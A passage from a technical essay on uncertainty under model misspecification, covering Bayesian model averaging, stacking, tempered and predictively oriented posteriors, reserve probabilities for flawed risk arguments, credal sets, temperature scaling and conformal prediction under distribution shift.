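This is the correct calculation if one of the candidates is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. In the M-complete case the truth is outside the list but someone could write it down, and in the M-open case nobody can. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an M-open example. The data come from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidates are bell curves of the same width centred on 1, 2, and so on up to 8. As data accumulate, model averaging puts all its weight on the curve centred on 3. Each data point adds an average of 0.1 to the log odds of that curve over the one centred on 4, so after 200 points the odds are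 typically about 500 million to one. The posterior over straight lines concentrated on a wrong line in the same way.

Stacking chooses the weights by held-out prediction instead. The analyst leaves out each data point in turn, predicts it with every model fitted to the rest, and finds the non-negative weights w_k, summing to one, that maximise

(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | other data, M_k)

The weighted sum is inside the logarithm, so the score applies to the combined forecast. Two wrong models can therefore both keep some weight if the combination predicts better than either alone. With unlimited data in this example, stacking would give about 62% of the weight to the curve centred on 3 and 38% to the one centred on 4. The combination loses about 0.01 per observation on the logarithmic score, compared with 0.08 for the best single candidate.

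The mixture still does not reproduce the true distribution, because any mixture of bell curves with different centres is wider than its components, and here the components already have the right width. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out more generally that weighted averages cannot recover a true distribution that does not arise from weighted averaging.

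Model averaging is also sensitive to choices that should not matter. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 1,000 barely changes the fitted model, but divides that model's posterior probability by roughly 100. Listing the same model more than once also changes the average, though it does not change a stacked forecast. With 15 data points, the odds for the curve centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 are typically about 4.5 to 1, so an analyst who lists the second curve five times will tend to favour it.

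In another of their simulations, the true model was among the candidates, but model averaging still did much worse than stacking when samples were large, because of the priors on the parameters. Stacking was unstable with very small samples, and its fast approximation to held-out prediction was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Stacking also sets its weights using past cases, so their quality depends on how closely future cases resemble those.

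### Tempering the posterior

Even with a single family of models, an analyst can limit how quickly the posterior becomes certain. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case that needs this. They fitted ordinary linear regression, which assumes equal noise everywhere, to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex models. Their repair raises the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate:

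posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w = 0.5, 10,000 data points count as 5,000. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method sets w by sequential prediction. For each value of w, it computes the expected logarithmic loss on the next point for a model drawn from the posterior on the earlier points, and adds up these losses over the dataset. It then picks the value with the smallest total. Grünwald and van Ommen report encouraging results on their own data.

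A posterior with an exponent on the likelihood no longer follows from the rules of conditional probability, so it needs another justification. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the usual justification. The ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises the expected logarithmic loss on the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. This is true whether or not the model is correct, so an analyst may change the loss's weight w or use a different loss. A different loss can help with outliers, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit and a few improbable observations can dominate the fit. But the construction does not guarantee that the resulting spread is meaningful, so many methods for choosing w try to match the spread to how much estimates vary across repeated samples.

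Jewson notes that one learning rate cannot in general give every parameter's posterior the right width. In the parabola example, the slope of the fitted line needs w = 0.66, while the height of the line at x = 0 needs no correction.

Tempering also barely moves the centre of the posterior. At x = 1 the fitted line is wrong by 0.67, but its posterior standard deviation is 0.0063. Raising the standard deviation to 0.67 would require a w of about 0.00009, which makes 10,000 data points count as roughly one. An analyst would choose so small a w only if they already knew that the line was wrong.

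### Posteriors built for prediction

Recent work changes what the posterior is for. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, extend the idea behind stacking from a list of models to every parameter value in a family. Let Q be a distribution over the parameters θ. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i ∫ log p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior) / n

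and the predictively oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i log ∫ p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior) / λ

where λ controls how much the data count relative to the prior. The first formula averages the scores of individual models, and the best way to do well on an average is to put all the weight on the top scorer. The second scores the averaged forecast. If the model is correct, the second posterior narrows to the true parameters much as the first does. If a mixture predicts better than any single model, it settles on the mixture and stays spread out, however much data arrives.

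McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression that cannot produce the long tail of the true distribution. The ordinary posterior's intervals were systematically overconfident at nominal levels above 90%, and the new posterior's coverage was far better.

They also fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 golf putts, with distance as the only input. The ordinary posterior for the effect of distance had one narrow peak. The predictively oriented posterior had two, and the researchers suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The two peaks are useful evidence that one logistic curve does not fit, but weaker evidence of two groups, because the data include only distances and results. A single group whose success falls with distance along a different curve could produce the same pattern.

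The forecasts are guaranteed to become calibrated as data grow if some mixture of the models reproduces the true process, but otherwise they generally do not. For instance, no mixture of straight lines reproduces the parabola, because the mean of such a mixture is also a straight line. The mixture's spread can grow towards the ends of the range, where the line is most wrong, but this does not correct the mean.

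Computation has been the other obstacle, since nobody can write down the new posterior's density directly. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, found an approximation that standard samplers can handle. It samples m copies of the parameters jointly and scores their average forecast. Up to constants, the expected predictive error is at most

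error of the best mixture + log(n)/√n + 1/m

for well-behaved scoring rules. More data shrink the second term and more copies shrink the third. Only a different family of models can shrink the first.

### A reserve for a flawed argument

Averaging and stacking share out 100% of the probability among forecasts that someone has already specified. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a calculation for the case in which all of them may be wrong. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), and the reader needs P(X):

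P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

which is about a hundred times the model's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the second term, so recalculating the first more precisely would achieve nothing. The next table keeps the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and varies the risk if the model is flawed.

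| Risk if the model is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of the model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 |

Past errors give some evidence of how likely a model is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. They also suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. The developer of a deployed AI system could estimate the chance of a flaw by counting how many earlier releases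 turned out to have a structural fault.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this, and their corrected bound was lower than the original. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. With any realistic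 chance of a flaw in the argument, a number that small contributes almost nothing to the total risk.

### Where the last number could come from

The risk if the model is flawed is the hardest term to estimate. For the collider, Ord and colleagues say "we really have very little idea" what it is.

A failure record that does not depend on the model can put a bound on the failure rate. If a system has had no failures in N independent uses, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/N. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 uses without failure. The bound holds even if the model is wrong, but it assumes that future uses resemble past ones. It is also weak for catastrophes, for which nobody can collect a long record. Near misses can help. Ord and colleagues point out that if the same model predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can compare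 those predictions with what happens.

A second argument can reduce the term if it would still hold when the first fails. In the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the first argument was that any black holes it produced would evaporate. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and that charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. A third, based on the survival of dense stars, covered the possibility that both were wrong. The reduction is largest when the arguments are independent, but arguments by the same team using the same physics are not fully independent.

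Without large trials to draw on, experts have to estimate the chance that the model is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large trials either, and risk managers routinely work with contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

An analyst can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how low the risk given a flaw must be. In one illustration, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a collider that might kill 6.5 billion people. The second term, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw, must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and anyone who wants to proceed has to defend that figure.

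Doubt about a model can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when the model gives one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher. One objection to counting this doubt is that it would forbid every action, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. This reply works only where no plausible mechanism makes one choice more dangerous than the other.

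The correction is much smaller for ordinary risks, and they note that it might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. For deployed classifiers, the correction can fall in between. Suppose a classifier gives 99% confidence and is calibrated on familiar inputs, but there is a 5% chance that this input is outside its valid range, where it is wrong half the time. The chance of error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 3.5%, more than three times the 1% implied by the classifier's confidence.

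### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers use the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the claim that every theory formulated so far is false. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should always reserve some probability for it. That probability is difficult to update because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and a hypothesis that only denies the others does not determine one.

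An analyst can make up a probability, but the result will depend on it. In the parabola example, the analyst might give 99% to the best straight line, with noise of 0.31, and 1% to "something else", which expresses ignorance by spreading its probability evenly over outcomes from −0.5 to 1.5. The line then gains an average of 0.43 in log odds with each data point. After 20 points, the odds against "something else" have typically grown by a factor of more than 5,000, even though it is true. If "something else" had meant the parabola, it would have gained 1.15 per point instead. A vague alternative can therefore lose to a specific wrong model, so adding a broad "other" component to a Bayesian model may give no protection.

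The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon concluded in 1990 that scientists should only compare explicit theories with each other, because the catch-all then cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. That is reasonable for choosing between theories, but it doesn't help someone who needs the absolute probability of an accident. The practical alternative is to keep the reserve outside the Bayesian update and revise it only on evidence about the model as a whole, such as failed predictions or newly discovered faults.

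### Sets of probabilities

The reserve formula gives a single number even when its inputs are little better than guesses. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the analyst considers admissible. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

The simplest construction uses an ensemble. Suppose that three networks give the following probabilities for an object on the road.

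| Network | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The average probability of a pedestrian is 0.23, but the interval shows that one network put it at 0.4. All the distributions that fit inside the three intervals form a credal set. This set is a little larger than the networks' predictions require, since it includes distributions such as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which no weighted average of those predictions produces. An error that all the networks share does not widen the set, just as it does not increase the variance of a deep ensemble.

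A more principled construction admits every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a fraction α of the best model's. With α = 1, only the best model remains, and lower values admit more. This needs no prior, but α is a chosen threshold, not the probability that the set is right. Finding the admissible models normally means training many of them.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, need only one trained classifier, which they deliberately make worse. They add a constant to its raw score for one class on every training case, and find how far the constant can move up or down before the likelihood falls below the fraction α. Adding each of the two extreme constants to that class's score on a new input gives the upper and lower probabilities of the class. They repeat this for each class. The method needs only the raw scores,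 so it works on large pretrained models that are impractical for users to retrain. In one example, an image classifier misclassified a ship in dry dock, and the method gave wide probability intervals for ship, truck and automobile.

Adding a constant to a class's raw score multiplies the odds of that class by a fixed factor. If the training data are consistent with anything from half to double the original odds, an input with a probability of 50% gets an interval from 33% to 67%, and one with 99% gets 98% to 99.5%. The factor is the same for every input, familiar or not, so if the classifier classifies a squashed bug as a digit with 99% confidence, that interval will be narrow too. In tests on unfamiliar images, Hofman and colleagues found that methods using several trained models were slightly better at detecting them but took much more computation to train.

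Likelihood sets are also limited to the model family. For the straight line fitted to 10,000 points from the parabola, the set with α = 0.05 contains predicted means from about 0.32 to 0.35 at x = 1, where the true mean is 1. With 100 points, the range would be ten times wider and would still exclude the true mean. A set of distributions over ten digits likewise cannot give any probability to the bug.

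### Can one distribution express ignorance?

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a single probability cannot express ignorance. In their example, the probability of drawing the ace of spades from a complete standard deck is 1/52, but an unknown deck may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. Someone who still answers 1/52 hides their ignorance of what the deck contains, whereas a credal set can express it with a wide interval of probabilities.

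They add that supposedly uninformative priors depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose that all anyone knows about a cube is that its sides are between 0 and 1 metre long. A uniform prior on length gives a 1/2 chance that they are shorter than half a metre, whereas a uniform prior on volume gives 1/8. (Manchingal and colleagues make this criticism of Jeffreys' prior, which is a mistake, since Harold Jeffreys designed that prior to give the same answer in either case.)

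Bayesians reply that a second-order distribution represents the ignorance. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. A Bayesian may give both a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but with a narrow distribution over the first coin's bias and a uniform one over the second's. Ten heads in a row would then raise the probability of another to about 50.5% for the first coin and 92% for the second. Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical models, which place priors over priors, can represent this kind of uncertainty. Their remaining objection is mostly that such models require a great deal of computation for large problems.

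In experiments by Manchingal and colleagues on a standard image benchmark, four set-based methods generally separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than four Bayesian and ensemble methods, and combined high accuracy with lower calibration error. But some of these methods also differ in how their networks are trained, so the results do not show that using sets caused the improvement. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that most set-based methods lack coverage guarantees and that researchers have not agreed on how to compare them.

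A stronger Bayesian counterargument is that complete ignorance prevents learning. If the credal set for the untossed coin contains every beta distribution, the standard family of priors for a coin's bias, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. It still does after ten heads, or a million, because however many tosses there are, the set includes priors that put so much weight on tails that the tosses hardly affect them.

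The statistician Peter Walley solved this by admitting only priors that count as much as a fixed number of imaginary tosses, s. With s = 2, the interval after ten heads runs from 10/12 to 1, and it keeps narrowing as data arrive. But someone has to choose s, and that choice determines how fast the interval narrows. The set-based approach therefore needs a prior judgement too, although a user can see its effect in the width of the interval.

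## What calibration and conformal prediction guarantee when the model is wrong

Discrepancy terms, stacking and credal sets all require someone to build uncertainty into the model. Calibration methods instead correct a finished model's outputs by comparing them with recorded outcomes, so nobody has to know what is wrong with the model. Some of their guarantees hold for any model, however badly misspecified, but only on average over one population of cases.

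### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before that conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer runs the trained classifier on labelled cases held out from training and picks the T that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty. All later predictions use that T. A value above 1 lowers confidence. With two classes and T = 2, for example, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 10 to 1, so a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

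Temperature scaling works surprisingly well on the data it is meant for. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested it on a 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 classes. The network's expected calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible correction, which mixes all the logits, overfitted the validation images and raised the error to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

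Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best T, the average penalty implied by the rescaled classifier's own probabilities equals the average penalty it incurs on the held-out cases. A variant sets T so that average confidence equals accuracy. Either way, adjusting one number satisfies one equation about an average. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out cases, the best T is zero, and calibration makes it completely certain of every prediction. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, and a simple safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

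Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 forecasts, a two-class classifier originally gave 95% confidence on every case and was right on 80. Temperature scaling finds T ≈ 2.1, which lowers every forecast to 80% and the calibration error from 15% to zero. But the classifier gave familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same logits, so no rescaling can give them different confidence levels, and the correction fails as soon as the mix of inputs changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a 2019 comparison of calibration methods by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that accuracy and calibration both got worse under shifted data.

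### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible outcomes instead of a single probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes it as making no assumptions at all about the model. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and freeze it.
2. On the remaining calibration cases, compute a score for how badly each prediction fits its outcome. For a numerical forecast this can be the absolute residual, and for a classifier it can be 1 minus the probability of the true class.
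3. Choose a permitted miss rate α. With n calibration cases, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gives 90% coverage. If all 100 cases, including the new one, are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the prediction set contains the true outcome. This argument does not depend on how the predictions were made.

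(The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the long-run coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 cases about 1 point.)

In the example of the straight line fitted to a parabola, suppose the analyst knows from the instrument's data sheet that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, assumes the line is correct, and reports 90% intervals of 1/3 ± 0.16. These intervals contain only about 31% of outcomes. Conformal prediction takes its cutoff from the actual residuals, which include the line's error, and widens the intervals to 1/3 ± 0.50. This restores 90% coverage even if nobody notices the curve. The table compares these results with conformal intervals around a correctly specified parabola, assuming plenty of data.

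| | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| Width of interval | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage at x = 0 | 95% | 90% |
| Coverage at x = 0.58 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Coverage at x = 1 | 5% | 90% |

So the price of a wrong model is partly width, which the user can see, and partly uneven coverage, which the user cannot.

Average coverage can also meet its target when the procedure misses every outcome that the model cannot represent. Suppose that squashed bugs cover 1 in 100 of the pages that the zip-code reader receives, so that no set of digits is right for those pages. If the calibration pages include bugs at the same rate, and count as misses, the procedure can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering about 91% of the normal pages and none of the pages with bugs. If the staff who label the pages throw away the ones with bugs, the guarantee does not apply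 to pages with bugs at all.

### Why nobody can promise coverage for every input

Barber and colleagues use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% coverage across all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right for enough older patients. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them.

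When inputs vary continuously, no method can give a useful guarantee of coverage at every input x without assumptions about the data. A finite dataset almost never contains two cases with exactly the same x, so it cannot rule out that outcomes behave differently at any particular x. A method that guarantees coverage at every x, whatever the distribution, has to allow for this, and Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every x. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result as showing that any such method must produce a trivial prediction set. An analyst can get close to coverage at every x as data accumulate by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with x, which is itself an assumption about structure.

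Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which is to achieve the target coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They proved that no method can do much better than the crude solution of running the ordinary method with a miss rate of αδ instead of α. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients this way means giving everyone 99.5% intervals.

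In the straight-line example, guaranteeing 90% coverage in every tenth of the inputs requires running conformal prediction at 99%, which widens the intervals from ±0.50 to ±0.72. Coverage in the worst tenth, where x is below −0.9 or above 0.9, then reaches 90%, but coverage at x = 1 is still only about 70%. Adding an x² term to the model would have given 90% coverage everywhere with intervals less than a quarter as wide. Conformal prediction can compensate for a model's error by widening the intervals, but finding and fixing the error usually allows much narrower ones.

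### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

The impossibility result applies to *all* groups above a certain size. The problem becomes manageable if the analyst names a few groups beforehand, because each group can have its own cutoff. Splitting the example at |x| = 0.9 gives intervals of ±0.42 for the inner inputs and ±0.72 for the outer ones, with 90% coverage in both groups. The average width is about 0.89, which is narrower than with one common cutoff. Coverage at x = 1 is still about 70%, because the guarantee holds only on average within the outer group.

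Groups can overlap, as when a patient is both over 65 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a cutoff for each group an input belongs to and using the largest. Each group needs enough calibration cases, and with a very rich collection of groups the method reduces to the crude solution.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to probabilities. A forecaster is multicalibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies within every group in a chosen collection, at each level of stated probability. The standard way to get there is to search for a group and a probability level where the two differ, shift those forecasts by the gap, and repeat. Each shift improves the Brier score. If the gap is g and the affected forecasts are a share s of all cases, the average score falls by

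s × g²

In the example of 100 forecasts at 80%, the unfamiliar inputs make up a tenth of the cases and have a gap of 0.60, so correcting them lowers the Brier score by 0.036. Correcting the familiar inputs, which have a gap of about 0.07, lowers it by another 0.004. Together, the two corrections account for the earlier drop from 0.16 to 0.12. Because a Brier score cannot go below zero, only a limited number of sizeable corrections are possible, so the search has to stop.

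A multicalibrated forecaster also stays calibrated when the mix of groups changes, provided the inputs within each group are of the same kind as before. But somebody has to define the groups using recorded information. Uber could not have checked calibration separately for pedestrians crossing mid-block if its logs never marked them that way.

### Three failures of exchangeability

The rank argument no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Three studies from 2026 measured how far coverage then falls, each under a different kind of change.

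In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five ranked every ill patient in the test set above every healthy one. Eniolade used 60 patients to set the conformal cutoffs, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on the 61 test patients, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

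This was a very harsh test. The Boston data are a small public sample meant for workshops and software development, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not a validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. In Vellore 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 24% in Boston, where Eniolade derived the diagnosis from a formula for kidney function. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance would. Logistic regression gave each of them a single label, which was correct for 23.7%. That is exactly the share who were ill, so it had probably labelled everyone as ill. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a hospital adopts a model with care, but they do show that nominal 90% coverage doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage elsewhere.

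(One result in the study needs a different explanation from the one it gets. Eniolade attributes logistic regression's 80% coverage on the Indian test set to its poorly calibrated probabilities. But the guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and with so few patients a shortfall of that size is within two standard deviations of the target.)

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tests conformal prediction on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms or shipping conditions of an order. Lee trained the models on data up to February 2020, set the cutoffs using data from the following months, and tested on data from after July 2020. The target was again 90% coverage. Average coverage fell to between 12% and 22% on three tasks and to between 73% and 87% on four, and stayed at 99.9% on the last. Small samples cannot explain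 these results, because each task had at least 35,000 calibration cases and 50 separately trained models.

All eight tasks went through the same months of the pandemic, so the differences must come from the tasks and their models. In two of the three worst cases, the model relied most on the sales document number. Only about 2% of those numbers occurred in both the training and test periods, so little of what the model learned from them could apply to the test data. New document numbers probably don't fully explain the drops in coverage, because the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019. On the worst tasks, the prediction sets also got smaller as coverage collapsed, so a user who took a small set as a sign of confidence would have trusted the models most when they were failing.

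Coverage can fail even when the inputs and outcomes do not change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification questions. They varied only two settings used to run the models, temperature and quantisation (storing a model's numbers with less precision to save memory), in 12 combinations. They calibrated under each combination but kept the deployed setting at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

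| Benchmark | Same setting | Other settings, mean | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

These figures are averages over the eight models, and the lowest coverage for any one model was 0.443, on MMLU-Pro. Average coverage on a fourth benchmark stayed within a few points of the target.

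Much of the damage occurs because lowering the temperature increases the ratios between probabilities. Suppose a model at temperature 2 gives a wrong one-word answer three times the probability of the right one. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer is 3⁴, or 81, times as probable. A cutoff that includes the right answer at the higher temperature will often exclude it at the lower one.

As in Waymo's school-bus failure, the operator made the change. That makes this the easiest of the three failures to prevent, since an operator knows its own settings and can recalibrate after changing them. If the setting may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest computing a cutoff for each setting and using the largest, which brought coverage back to about 90% or more in nearly every case. But valid sets can still be too large to be useful. On MMLU-Pro, even calibration under the right setting gave sets that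 averaged about seven answers, out of at most ten.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old calibration cases are still informative, but they occur in the wrong proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives each calibration score a weight proportional to

w(x) = frequency of x in deployment / frequency of x in calibration

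and takes the cutoff from the weighted scores. Suppose that the straight-line model now receives only inputs beyond 0.9 in either direction. The unweighted intervals would cover about 27% of outcomes. Weighting ignores the inner inputs, raises the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.72, and restores 90% coverage on the new population.

This requires three things. First, outcomes must depend on inputs in the same way as before, which rules out concept shift. Second, deployment inputs must fall within the range of the calibration inputs, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out. For example, calibration cases between −1 and 1 provide no information about x = 2, however they are weighted. Third, the analyst must know the weights.

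Even when the weights are known, weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes. The effective size is usually estimated as (Σw)² / Σw². If unfamiliar inputs go from a tenth of the cases to half, they get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0.56, so 1,000 calibration cases count as about 360. Guarantees based on the largest weight can be much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a weight of about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Under any bound that scales with the largest weight, the calibration set counts as about 21 times smaller, although by the usual estimate it loses only about a sixth of its size.

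In practice analysts estimate the weights, which means fitting another model that can be wrong. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, deal with this by giving each weight a range. Their method outputs an upper and a lower probability, as a credal set does. They argue that guaranteeing a single calibrated forecast generally requires strong assumptions, so they instead guarantee that the band between the two probabilities contains a calibrated forecast.

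The bands can be wide. Take 99 similar calibration cases with equal weights, 66 of which had outcomes below some threshold. If the weights are exactly right, the probability that the next outcome is below the threshold lies between 66% and 67%. If every weight might be half or double its estimate, the formula gives a band from 33% to 89%. Almost all of this uncertainty is about how the population has changed, so ten times as many cases would hardly narrow the band unless they also helped to estimate the weights more precisely.

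### Adjusting the cutoff as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does without any model of the change. It requires the true outcome after each prediction and adjusts the permitted miss rate α_t accordingly:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the outcome and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

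A short derivation shows how strong the guarantee is. Adding up the updates over T predictions gives

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

When α_t falls below 0, the set includes every outcome and cannot miss, and when α_t rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. This keeps α_t from going far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the miss rate over 10,000 predictions is within one percentage point of 10%, even if an adversary chooses the data.

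The guarantee does not ensure that the prediction sets are useful, however. A system could meet it by including every possible outcome nine times in ten and none the tenth time. Lee's experiments show a milder version of this problem. On the three supply-chain tasks where coverage had collapsed, the adaptive method raised it by between 48 and 72 percentage points. But on one of them, the sets grew to between 74% and 89% of all 459 classes, and Lee judged only one of the three tasks still usable.

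The method also depends on complete and prompt feedback. If it counts unreported misses as hits, and only half of all misses are reported, the true miss rate will settle near 20% instead of 10%. With reports as late as those that Ford received of the BlueCruise crashes, the cutoff would drift the wrong way in the meantime. The guarantee also assumes that the list of outcomes is complete, since a set with every digit in it still misses the bug. (An operator who only wants to know whether exchangeability has failed can run a conformal test martingale on the same stream of outcomes.)

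### Training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes

An operator can sometimes collect a few hundred labelled cases from the new population. That is too few to retrain a large model, but enough to restore average coverage by recalculating the conformal cutoff. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the new data to improve coverage on the hard cases as well.

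They split the new cases into two parts. On the first part, they train an "audit" model to predict whether the original classifier will be right. The audit model can use the input itself, the classifier's confidence, and measures of how far the input is from the training data. With two classes, its output converts directly into a new forecast. If the classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that prediction a 30% chance of being right, the new probability of a tumour is 30%. They use the second part to set a conformal cutoff for the new forecasts. Average coverage holds even if the audit model is poor, because the rank argument applies to any model.

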